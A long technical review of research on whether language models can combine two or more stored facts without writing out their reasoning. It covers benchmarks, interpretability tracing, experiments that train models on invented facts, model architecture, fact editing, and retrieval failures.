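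Yang, Kassner and colleagues also judged 85 percent of the original GPT-3 questions to be open to shortcuts. If models used those shortcuts, the 40 percent gap underestimated how often they failed to combine facts. The researchers' filter is imperfect because the developers of commercial models do not publish their training data and a search of public corpora can miss documents. It also selects for unusual pairings, while people mostly ask about things that do appear together, for which a shortcut often gives the right answer. The filtered score is therefore a good measure of whether a model can combine facts, but it probably understates how often models answer ordinary two-hop questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues (2024) used a stricter control in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by training models on invented facts.

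### Two, three and four hops in newer models

At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt made a harder set of questions about real facts, which he described in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. The questions link facts mainly through numbers. To answer a two-hop question such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium, the model has to recall that the number is 43 and then that George de Hevesy won the 1943 prize. A three-hop version might also require the day of the month on which the winner was born.

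Numbers make good bridge entities because they have little to do with the items they link. A document is unlikely to connect technetium with de Hevesy for the reason the question requires. Greenblatt gave each type of question enough possible answers that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5 percent of the time. He also avoided phrases that work almost like names. Andrew Johnson is so often introduced as "the 17th US president" that asking for the 17th president's birthday is closer to a one-hop question than a two-hop one.

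GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of the three-hop questions. Newer models did much better, especially when filler tokens, which are extra tokens with no content, followed the question. The filler here was a count from 1 to 300.

| | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
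| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Newer models did not always do better, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the beginning of the model's reply and marking any response that included reasoning as wrong. This unusual prompt may have lowered the scores. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the interface returning the text, which would have raised the scores.

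A second experiment in the same post found that adding a step that depends on an earlier result lowered accuracy far more than requiring two facts did. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao had predicted that models would go on struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. His easier test question was to add Euler's age at death to uranium's atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each answered it correctly 128 times out of 128. On a larger set of such sums, they scored 89.0 and 85.7 percent. Greenblatt then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, and the scores fell to 36.0 and 7.3 percent. A model can look up both numbers in a sum at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has the total.

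These scores count every question, including any whose facts the model did not know. Greenblatt tried to choose well-known facts, but when he restricted the two-hop test to the ones he thought most familiar, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent. It probably missed some of the earlier questions because it could not recall the facts. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60 to 53 percent with the same restriction, which he could not fully explain.

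In January 2026, the best models did no better than chance at four hops, but later models have improved on these results. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested models without written reasoning on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. They measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the newer Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes on the same tasks, though the estimate is rough because Astra is close to the top of the scale. Astra clearly improved on tasks that need steps in sequence, including look-ups over several hops.

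### The same chains from memory and in context

Detkov, Karish and colleagues screened for missing facts in *ImplicitHop* (October 2026). They built chains of one to six hops from Wikidata, 200 of each length, using relations with a single correct answer, such as director, founder or birth year. They dropped chains in which Wikidata directly linked two items that were not neighbours in the chain, and chains in which one item's name gave away a later one. Both rules make shortcuts less likely, though two items can appear in the same document without being linked in Wikidata.

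The researchers then tested each model on the chains in different conditions. In the memory condition, the prompt contained only the question. Before scoring a chain, the researchers asked the model about each of its facts separately, and they excluded the chain if the model missed any. In the context condition, the prompt stated the facts but replaced every real name with an invented one, so the model could not answer from memory. The prompt also contained sixteen decoy chains with the same relations. It might therefore include seventeen sentences about a director, and the model could identify the relevant one only by starting from the right film.

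With reasoning switched off, versions of the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94 percent of three-hop questions when the facts were in context. From memory, they correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions and at most 12 percent of questions with four or more hops, although they knew every fact. The invented names and decoys should have made the context condition harder, so they can't explain its higher scores.

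More likely, each hop is simpler when the facts are in the prompt, because the model only needs to find the current name and copy what follows it. Greenblatt makes this point about a similar test, in which Opus 4.5 received a complete table for each hop, such as every physics prize with its winner. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75 percent of the four-hop questions. It did much worse when it had to recall such facts from memory.

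The models did poorly on long chains even when the facts were in context. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99 percent at three hops to 81 at four, 58 at five and 29 at six. Each added hop removed a larger proportion of the remaining correct answers, whereas a constant risk of error per hop would have removed the same proportion each time. The pattern looks more like a network running out of layers. Accuracy from memory also falls faster than independent errors would predict. If every extra hop succeeded as often as the second, the best of the three models would answer 0.64³, or 26 percent, of the four-hop questions correctly.

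The models did best when the prompt stated the facts using real names. At six hops, they scored 36 to 71 percent, compared with 4 to 29 percent with invented names and 2 to 6 percent from memory alone. Supplying the facts therefore helps most when they are about things the model already knows. This condition cannot show how much of the gain came from combining the facts, because real names also trigger associations the model learned in training.

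Models can still fail at two hops when the facts are in context. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. The three models could name a neighbour of a given point 99 to 100 percent of the time, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. This task differs from following a chain of facts, which has just one next item at each hop, because a point may have several neighbours and the model must also rule out points that are only one step away.

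The ability to combine facts without written reasoning seems to appear only at large scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained on ordinary text by asking for a person's year of birth. When the prompt gave the year directly, all the models scored above 99 percent. When they had to work out the year through a second person, most stayed close to random guessing, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50 percent. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

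### Following an answer through the layers

Test scores don't show where an answer fails, so researchers have looked at what the network computes before it answers. At every layer, a transformer holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden representation. Researchers can translate this representation into words by treating it as the final layer's output and checking which tokens it makes likely. Another method, Patchscopes, copies the representation into a second prompt of short descriptions, such as "Syria is a country in the Middle East", and lets the model continue. If the continuation describes John Lennon, for example, the representation contained information that identifies him.

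Yang and colleagues used the first method to test each hop. They changed "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" in a prompt and checked whether Stevie Wonder became more prominent inside the network, which happened in about 70 percent of cases. They then artificially strengthened the model's recall of him. In 60 percent of cases, this brought its answer about the singer's mother closer to the answer it gave when the prompt named Stevie Wonder. Both effects occurred in about 40 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance.

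Results varied widely around that average. For up to 23 percent of question types, both hops showed up in more than 80 percent of cases. In the Llama 2 family, larger models were clearly better at the first hop but hardly better at the second. This fits the GPT-3 result, in which knowledge grew faster with model size than the ability to combine it.

Biran and colleagues then used Patchscopes to trace, in order, the steps that six models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters take to complete prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

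1. In the early layers, the representation at "Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon, the bridge entity.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last word of the prompt, "is".
3. In the later layers, the representation at "is" comes to encode Yoko Ono, and the model outputs her name.

In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17. The researchers found the bridge entity in 41 to 78 percent of the questions that the models got wrong, almost as often as in those they got right, so the models had often completed the first hop before they failed.

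The researchers suspected that models often identified the bridge entity, the one linking the two facts, too late to retrieve the second fact. A model asked directly for John Lennon's spouse can use all its layers to retrieve the answer. If a two-hop question requires it to work out Lennon first, it identifies him only partway through, and the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his wife. On average, the bridge entity appeared in later layers for wrong answers than for right ones in four of the six models, but in slightly earlier layers in the other two, so timing alone is weak evidence for this explanation.

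The researchers tested the idea with a method they call back-patching. They recorded a representation at a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and let the computation run on from there, so the information passed again through layers that could retrieve the missing fact. Depending on the model and on which token they patched, this produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the questions that the model had got wrong even though it could answer each part separately.

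Those percentages are an upper limit on what the method could achieve, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A network with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs, so some successes may be luck. But the pairs that worked clustered where the explanation predicts, with patches of the last token usually moving information from the upper layers to the lower ones. Nobody can yet use the method as a repair, because choosing the right pair in advance would require knowing the answer. Zhang and colleagues propose looped networks, which reuse the same layers, as a more practical way of giving the second hop what was available to the first.

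*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives a clear example of a large commercial model making two hops internally. The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a more readable model that approximates the original using 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. There they traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas. The Texas features, combined with features for naming a capital, made "Austin" more likely.

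Then they changed the activity in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This amounts to running the premise test inside the network. The conclusion changed correctly when the intermediate fact did, so the answer depended on that fact.

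Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin alongside the two-step path, so a model can combine facts and use an association in the same answer. The example shows that two-step reasoning occurs, but not how common it is. The method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from those successes.

### Two routes to the same answer

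Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for these routes across whole sets of questions. They examined cases in which a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered both steps and the combined question correctly. On some tasks, the intermediate answer clearly appeared in the middle layers. For instance, when the model had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish word. On other tasks, the intermediate answer did not appear, and the model could, for example, go from a film to its director's birth year with no detectable trace of the director.

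Most individual answers fell clearly into one group or the other. The strength of the intermediate signal was only weakly related to accuracy, so both routes can produce correct answers. It was more closely related to how the model represents the first and last items. For example, the model tends to go straight from a film to its director's birth year when the same shift leads from one representation to the other for every film. How well a single shift fit the examples accounted for about 65 percent of the variation between tasks. It is not known why some pairs of items have this relationship, though the training data are an obvious candidate.

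The network may have identified the director even when none is visible, because it could represent the director in a form that the method misses. If the direct route is real, though, the model would have stored the link between the film and the birth year as a separate fact. Correcting the director stored in the model would then leave the birth year unchanged. Yang and colleagues raise the same problem for model editing. If a model recalls combined facts instead of deriving them, correcting the basic facts would not be enough.

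Liu and colleagues found that on two-hop questions the bridge entity became readable in earlier layers than the final answer, but with more hops the answer often became readable before the bridge entities that should lead to it. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the answer first appeared at layer 4 on average, and the first bridge entity between layers 5 and 6. The researchers suggest that early layers recall many related items at once and later layers select among them. An answer that appears this early may also be a sign of a shortcut, and they accept that the two are connected. The experiments covered only two small models, so it is unclear whether larger ones behave the same way.

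Their account explains the compositionality gap differently. When a model answered each separate question correctly but got the combined question wrong, the facts needed for the later hops were less visible in the early layers than in successful cases. A model may recall a fact when asked about it directly but not when it needs that fact to answer a longer question. If so, the gap partly reflects failures of recall that the separate questions did not detect.

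Other errors occur when a model retrieves the facts it needs but fails to combine them. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, and followed each question with a row of dots as filler tokens. They found the first number in the representations of the early dots, the second in those of later dots, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When a model got the sum wrong, both numbers were still present in its representations but the total was missing.

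Filler also helped these models, by widely varying amounts. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 21 to 24 percent on such sums, and from 61 to 70 percent on questions like the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The dots gave the network extra positions to compute at, but no extra sequence of layers, because the model wrote down no results to read back. To check that the model used what it computed at the dots, the researchers took questions that each added a number to a single fact, and inserted the stored values for the dots from one question into another. The answer to the question that supplied the values rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs. It became the output 13 percent of the time, so the dots influenced the answer but did not determine it alone.

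### Immediate answers and ordinary use

All these tests stop the model from writing out intermediate steps, which chat models can usually do. When asked when a novel's author died, a current assistant will often name the author in its reply, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The difference between 92.8 percent and about 8 percent in the test by Yang, Kassner and colleagues shows how much this restriction can lower scores. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had a gap of 18 percent, against 49 percent for GPT-4o, which answered immediately. DeepSeek's reasoning model reduced the gap only from 41 to 31 percent. A low score on immediate answers is therefore not a chatbot's error rate, and remedies such as self-ask prompting, in which the model writes and answers its own sub-questions, work by letting it write out the intermediate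 steps.

Models that write out their reasoning still combine some facts silently. The sentence "British copyright in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* ended with the year 2020" depends on a date of death and a rule about copyright terms. If the model has written neither before it reaches the year, it has to combine them inside the network, as in these tests. Long answers in ordinary prose probably contain many such sentences, because writers seldom state every premise. *Physics of Language Models* adds that the effects of silent and written reasoning multiply, so a model that can take two hops in each written step could, in principle, reason twice as deeply in the same number of steps as a model that takes one.

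Each test question also specifies which facts to combine and in what order, but a person asking for an argument does not. The publisher who asks about an edition of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* mentions neither Orwell's death nor the seventy-year rule, so the model has to work out that it needs them. A model with no compositionality gap could still leave out the American copyright term.

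## Training models on invented facts

Researchers train models on invented facts because, with real ones, nobody outside the developer can fully rule out a shortcut. Suppose an experimenter makes up facts about Russ, his spouse Hay and Hay's birthplace that appear only in the experimenter's files. No other document links Russ to that city, so a model that immediately names it when asked where Russ's spouse was born must have combined two facts. The experimenter also knows how often each fact appeared in the training data, in what wording and next to which other facts.

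Researchers can teach invented facts to an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new documents. The model keeps its English and general knowledge. Training a network from scratch gives more complete control, but an affordable network would be small and know little else.

### The two-hop curse and its revision

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented trios of a person, a spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 of the trios, the training data included the two-hop question as well as the single facts, to teach the models how to combine them. For the other 243, the data included only the single facts, in separate documents and in thirty wordings each. The researchers then tested the models on the two-hop questions about these 243 trios.

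All four models learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they reasoned in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For the two open models, the researchers also measured the probability of the right city. It was about the same as that of a city taken from another question. A model that had partly learned the skill would have given the right city at least a slightly higher probability.

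Biran and colleagues had proposed one possible cause, the order in which the network stores facts across its layers. Balesni and colleagues doubted that this could explain a complete failure, because facts scattered at random across the layers would be in a usable order about half the time. They tested the idea anyway by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into the layers above them, which made almost no difference. They also added a training signal that pushed the network to represent the bridge entity partway through its layers. The network learned to do this for the trios it had been trained to combine, but not for the others.

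Llama 3 8B did answer some two-hop questions when both facts were in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among facts about ten other trios. The result for shared documents is weak evidence that the model combined the facts. A document containing "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing" (the names are ordinary words) also trains the model to predict "Showing" after "Russ", so it could answer without combining them. Placing facts about ten unrelated trios between the two sentences brought accuracy back to chance.

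The first version of the paper, from November 2024, suggested that the failure might be a fundamental limit of language models. Such a limit would have helped AI safety, since a model that can't combine facts internally would have to write out any complicated plan, where people could read it.

The revised paper dropped the word "curse" from its title and added an experiment that mixed invented and real facts. The experiment used 17 small datasets, each of which linked about twenty invented people to real things. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It then had to name the creator of her favourite language, using the fact from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 63 kinds of question, it answered about 20 percent correctly without written reasoning. It recalled more than 99 percent of the new facts but only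 about 65 percent of the real ones, so it combined the two in roughly a third of the cases in which it could recall both. The model did this unreliably, but its correct answers could not have come from a shortcut.

The same model therefore fails completely or succeeds fairly often, depending on where the second fact came from. In preliminary tests, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the use of paraphrases did not account for the difference. The experiment on Russ and Hay would be misleading by itself, because it would suggest that the skill was missing. Scores on real facts could also mislead, since the model might have used shortcuts to get the answers right.

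Balesni and colleagues hypothesize that the failure comes from how the model learns the name that links the two facts. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to process "Hay" as an input. Nothing in the training makes the two internal forms of Hay match, so the result of the first lookup may not be usable in the second. Scala, by contrast, had appeared in both roles in many of the documents the model was trained on before the experiment. That might be why the mixed facts combined, although the revised paper does not settle this.

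### Which fact needs practice

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained all 40,000 facts singly, along with 273,600 two-hop examples built from only 95 percent of the facts. After long training, the network could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second hop in other examples, even if the first fact had appeared only singly. When the second fact was one of the 2,000 that had appeared only singly, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training went on.

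This matches the experiment on favourite languages, where the unpractised fact about Nadia was the first hop. The fact about Scala's creator came from pretraining, which may have included text that used it as a second hop.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the network, which had eight layers. The network had usually identified the bridge entity by the fifth layer. To check that this representation was general, they replaced it with the same entity's representation from a different fact. Early in training, the replacement made the network answer incorrectly. Later it no longer did, and the network's accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time.

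The problem was in the upper layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, it has found the answer by the fifth layer, and the upper layers only turn it into the output word. A simple linear formula could predict nearly everything those layers did. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to retrieve the second fact, and they had learned to do that only for facts that appeared as second hops in training. A network can therefore store a fact in its lower layers, which is enough to answer a direct question, but Lack it in the upper layers, where the second hop of a two-hop question is answered.

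*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* compares how much information transformers of different sizes can hold. According to the paper, a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but only once if it writes out its reasoning.

If separate copies are the problem, sharing weights between layers should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four. Accuracy on questions with an unpractised second fact rose to 97 percent when the first fact had been practised, and to 84 percent when neither had. On Wikidata facts written in ordinary language, the figures were 79 and 66 percent.

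### Practice that does not transfer

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used symbols instead of sentences for most of its experiments. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports a similar test in English. The researchers invented 100,000 people with short biographies and gave each of them one friend and one enemy. They split these people into two groups of 50,000, with no friendships or enmities between the groups.

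A GPT-2 network with 124 million parameters, trained only on the biographies, correctly answered at least 97 percent of questions about single facts but about 1 percent of two-hop questions, such as where a person's friend was born. Fine-tuning on two-hop questions about one group of people raised its accuracy on that group to 8 percent, while its accuracy on the other group stayed at 1 percent. Networks up to six times larger did no better on the other group.

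The researchers then tried nine additions to the pretraining text, eight of which contained two-hop sentences about the first group only. Some of these sentences named the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", and others left it out. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the network on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested it on the remaining quarter and all of the second group.

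| Added to the pretraining text | Two-hop accuracy, first group | Two-hop accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts in database notation | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the friend's name out | 54% | 1% |
| The same, in database notation | 71% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and in database notation | 76% | 1% |

The extra text took space from the biographies, so the network sometimes learned the second group's single facts less well. In one condition, its accuracy on them dropped to 37 percent. This does not explain the zeros, however. When the researchers counted only the questions whose two parts the network answered correctly on their own, the network trained on the best mixture still got 60 percent right for the first group and none for the second.

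The 76 percent is less impressive than it looks, because a sentence such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can state the answer to a later test question outright. The network could store it as one more fact about Halloway and never look up Delia Crane. That would also explain why naming her made the sentences useless as practice, since the network could then predict "Ashford" from her name alone. The researchers suspect that the network learned associations tied to particular people instead of a reusable method. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent throughout, which is consistent with that explanation.

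### Training on answers or on every token

Many controlled experiments train a network to predict only the final answer, but developers train language models to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the two training methods in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They built two separate worlds of 500 entities each and wrote out all 10,000 single facts. They then added 10,000 two-hop sentences, all about the first world, and tested the networks on two-hop questions about the second.

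A standard transformer, a looped one and a recent looped design called DiscoLoop never got more than 1.2 percent of these questions right under either kind of training. The plain looped network's result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose shared layers worked well. The amount of practice may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues used about seven two-hop examples for every practised fact, while Zhang and Chen used two. Doubling the two to four did not help.

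Zhang and Chen therefore designed a family of looped networks called Baton. The first pass through the layers works out the bridge entity. The network then converts the result into the same list of numbers it uses when the entity's name appears in the text, and the second pass takes that list as input. This is close to written reasoning, except that the network doesn't write out the intermediate step.

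The conversion was essential. In one test, the researchers passed on the raw internal representation instead. The first pass still identified the right bridge entity at least 99.9 percent of the time, but accuracy on the second world fell from nearly 100 percent to about 2 percent. This strongly supports the idea that the result of one lookup can be in the wrong form for the next, at least in a network this small.

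When Zhang and Chen trained on answers alone, two of the three Baton versions learned to answer nearly all the questions about the second world and kept that ability. When they trained on every token instead, one of those two never learned the skill, and the other averaged 78 percent at its peak and 49 percent at the end. Its six runs finished between 14 and 86 percent.

The version that never learned shows how the training objective can interfere with learning. In a sentence of the form "a's mother's birthplace is c", training on every token rewards the network for predicting the word "birthplace" at the point where it should be identifying the mother. When the researchers removed that one target, the network reached 93 percent, but it later lost nearly all of this gain.

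The later decline in accuracy is harder to explain. The networks could still recall every individual fact about the second world, and in most runs the first pass still found the right bridge entity, but they failed at the second hop. Chance patterns in the selection of training sentences caused part of the decline, but accuracy still fell after Zhang and Chen removed those patterns from the targets. It stopped falling only when they also dropped every target in the two-hop sentences except the answer. They do not know why the dropped targets do harm.

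### How quickly ordinary text teaches the skill

Language models get some practice at combining facts from ordinary documents, which often do so. The birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* suggests that models learn slowly this way. The test's prompt has only seven short sentences and mentions three years. Picking one of those years at random would be right a third of the time, so the 50 percent that the largest transformers reached is a small gain for training runs that cost about $100,000 each.

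The test shows that a model can lack the skill of following a link even when the prompt contains all the facts it needs. Because the invented facts are in the prompt, the test does not measure whether a model can combine facts from memory. Other attributes and wordings gave similar results, as did networks that mixed attention with other kinds of layer. Tests by Detkov and colleagues showed that larger models do learn to follow links.

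The paper recommends including reasoning examples in the training text from early on, since later training tends to sharpen skills a model already has. This advice is based on earlier experiments in the same series. The study didn't test it, because all 64 models were trained on the same kind of web text.

Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The models could learn to answer without writing out their reasoning, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. A corpus with enough examples to teach two-hop chains could therefore have far too few to teach four-hop ones.

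### Exposure, architecture or objective

Researchers disagree about which of these causes matters most. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* attributes the failure to missing practice and calls exposure to combined facts a necessary condition. This is too strong in general, because the networks with shared layers and the Baton networks answered questions about facts they had never practised combining. It may well be true of standard transformers, which most language models are.

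For those, exposure and architecture look like two parts of one explanation. A standard transformer does its second lookup in higher layers than its first, so it has to learn a fact again in those layers before it can use it as a second hop. Training on single facts doesn't push it to form this second copy, since the lower copy is enough to answer them, but training on two-hop examples does. This explanation covers the asymmetry between first and second facts, the finding that a transformer must learn each fact twice, and the success of looped networks when they had enough examples.

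This explanation does not obviously cover the experiment in which Balesni and colleagues trained the second facts directly into higher layers. The model still failed, even though the copies were in the right place. Those layers had probably learned to look up Hay's birthplace from the written name "Hay", while the first hop delivered Hay in some other form. This is plausible because the Baton test found that the correct bridge entity was useless in the wrong form. A second copy has to be in the right layers and also respond to the form that the first hop produces.

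The case for the training objective is weaker. Zhang and Chen changed only the targets and got very different results, so the objective clearly matters in their setting. But their networks had about 3.4 million parameters and trained on the same 20,000 sentences 3,000 times. Commercial models also train on every token, and they can combine facts. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-hop questions about real facts correctly. Training on every token therefore can't make combining facts impossible, though it could still make it slower to learn.

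Results like Gemini's are also the main reason to doubt that small networks can stand in for the leading models. The researchers who trained the small networks reply that the problem is a missing training signal, which adding parameters cannot supply. Scores on real facts cannot settle this, because a large model may have practised using exactly those facts as second hops. To settle it, researchers would have to teach a leading model pairs of invented facts and test whether it combines them. GPT-4o is the closest to a leading model in these experiments, and it failed, but it is now well behind the best systems.

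Invented facts are also unusually isolated. Hay has only a spouse and a birthplace, whereas a real person or programming language appears in many sentences and roles. The experiments are therefore a better guide to facts that a model has seen rarely or learned late than to famous ones. For example, fine-tuning a model on a company's own records is similar to training it on the facts about Russ and Hay, so the model probably won't connect two of those records unless it can reason in writing.

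Practice might also explain why models in the tests by Yang, Kassner and colleagues combined facts far more often when the link between them was a country than when it was a year. People often write about the capital or president of the country where something happened, but they seldom write about who hosted the Olympics in the year somebody was born. Confirming this explanation would require access to the training data.

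### Changing a stored fact

Fact editing applies the premise test to a model's memory. In the copyright example, the prompt included the premise that Orwell died in 1960. Fact editing instead changes the model's weights so that it answers 1960 whenever someone asks when he died. If the model's assertions track the truth as its memory represents it, the model should then say that British copyright in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* lasts until the end of 2030.

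Researchers created MQuAKE for this kind of test in 2023. The counts for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B in the previous section come from the same question set. The editing methods of the time could usually make a model state the new fact, but the model then often failed on multi-hop questions that depended on it. For instance, it might name the new British prime minister but, when asked who the prime minister's spouse is, still name the previous one's.

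The work on invented facts suggests several reasons for this. Teaching Llama 3 8B about Nadia's favourite language was an edit that overwrote nothing, yet without written reasoning the model correctly answered only about 20 percent of the questions about the fact's consequences. Overwriting a fact is harder. If a transformer has learned the fact twice, an edit may change the copy used to answer direct questions and miss the one used as a second hop. The edit would also miss any consequence the model has stored as a separate fact, as a model may do with a film and its director's birth year.

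A failure after an edit is hard to interpret, because the editing method may be at fault rather than the way the model combines facts. Success is more informative, because no ordinary document gives 2030 as the end of Orwell's British copyright. A model that gives that date after the edit has almost certainly worked it out from the altered fact.

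## Writing out the steps and supplying the documents

A language model combines facts much more easily when it can write out its reasoning or read documents that a user or search engine supplies. Some failures remain, and new ones appear because the model now has to choose its own steps and find the relevant passages.

### One question, answered both ways

MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions drawn from Wikipedia, includes a question about which county the racing driver Lloyd Dane's birthplace is in. Dane was born in Eldon, Missouri, which is in Miller County. A model that answers immediately has to identify Eldon partway through its layers and find the county in the remaining layers.

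A model that first writes "Lloyd Dane was born in Eldon, Missouri" has split the problem into two one-hop questions. "Eldon" is now in the text, so it enters the network at the first layer, in the same form as in the text the model was trained on. The model can then use all its layers to look up the county. This is a practical example of what the proofs show, that written steps extend what a transformer can compute. Writing the step down also commits the model to whatever it wrote. If it writes "Eldon, Iowa", a real town in Wapello County, it will probably go on to name the wrong county.

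Documents can supply a fact that the model never learned. One of the passages supplied with this question describes Dane as a driver from Eldon, and another places Eldon in Miller County. The first doesn't give his birthplace, so the model has to assume he was born in Eldon. The model no longer needs to recall anything, which is a large advantage because the models in *ImplicitHop* did much better with facts in context than from memory. But it has to find both passages among everything else in the prompt.

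Press and colleagues introduced a method for splitting questions, self-ask prompting, in the 2022 paper that named the compositionality gap. The prompt begins with a few worked examples, each a series of follow-up questions and answers leading to a final answer, and the model imitates the pattern. For Dane, it would write "Where was Dane born?", answer "Eldon, Missouri", and then write "Which county is Eldon in?" Unlike ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which leaves the form of the reasoning open, self-ask makes the model state each sub-question explicitly, so a program can pick out the sub-questions, send them to a search engine and insert the results as the answers. Current reasoning models break questions down without such examples, but many search systems still alternate between questions and answers in this way.

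### Overlooked passages

When a model has the documents and still answers wrongly, it may have overlooked a relevant passage or failed to connect the passages it read. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tried to distinguish these failures. They gave models 18 documents per question, only two of which were relevant, and moved the relevant pair between the beginning, middle and end of the prompt. They used 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, a set about invented news events.

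In one condition, the prompt also told the model which two documents contained the answer. This should help a model that has overlooked a passage, but not one that can't combine the two. On MuSiQue it helped every model at every document position. Accuracy rose by 5 to 11 percentage points when the relevant documents were at the end, compared with 2 to 7 points at the beginning, where the models had needed less help. The instruction also cuts the candidates from 18 to two, which may make the facts easier to combine. The researchers therefore treat the gain as an upper limit on how much accuracy the models lose by overlooking evidence.

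Accuracy depended mostly on the passage in the worse position. Ministral 8B answered 29.7 percent of MuSiQue questions correctly with both passages at the beginning and 18.7 percent with both in the middle. With one in each place, it scored 21.5 percent, below the midpoint of 24.2. Qwen2.5 14B scored 35.7, 28.2 and 30.1 percent in the same three arrangements. The researchers call this the weakest link effect. The model needs both facts, so how often it can reliably answer is limited by how often it finds the harder one.

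Some of this follows from simple multiplication. If a model's chance of using one passage did not depend on whether it used the other, its score with the passages split would be the geometric mean of the other two scores, or 23.6 percent for Ministral and 31.7 percent for Qwen. Both models did slightly worse than that, so a badly placed passage did some extra damage. Their scores were still about a quarter of the way up from the worse score to the better one, whereas the paper's abstract suggests they fell all the way to the worse one. Zhang and colleagues called the pattern a "law" in their first version and, more cautiously, an "effect" in this 18-document setting in the published paper.

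Distance is another possible explanation, because passages in different parts of the prompt are also further apart. Within the same part, varying the distance between the two passages from one to five places usually changed accuracy by no more than about 3 points. That test did not cover the distances between passages in different parts, which were six or twelve places. But Qwen2.5 14B scored 30.1 percent at six places and 29.1 percent at twelve, so doubling the distance made little difference.

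Overlooked passages explain only part of the failure. When the prompt contained only the two relevant passages, the models still answered just 20 to 45 percent of the two-hop MuSiQue questions correctly. The scoring required the exact expected wording, but many errors would remain even with the 8 to 15 points that Zhang and colleagues estimate a more lenient method would add. Llama 3.1 8B missed 60 percent of the questions when given only the relevant passages, and 77 percent when the sixteen irrelevant documents were included. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate scores for the individual hops, so it is unclear how many of the errors on the relevant passages alone were failures to combine them.

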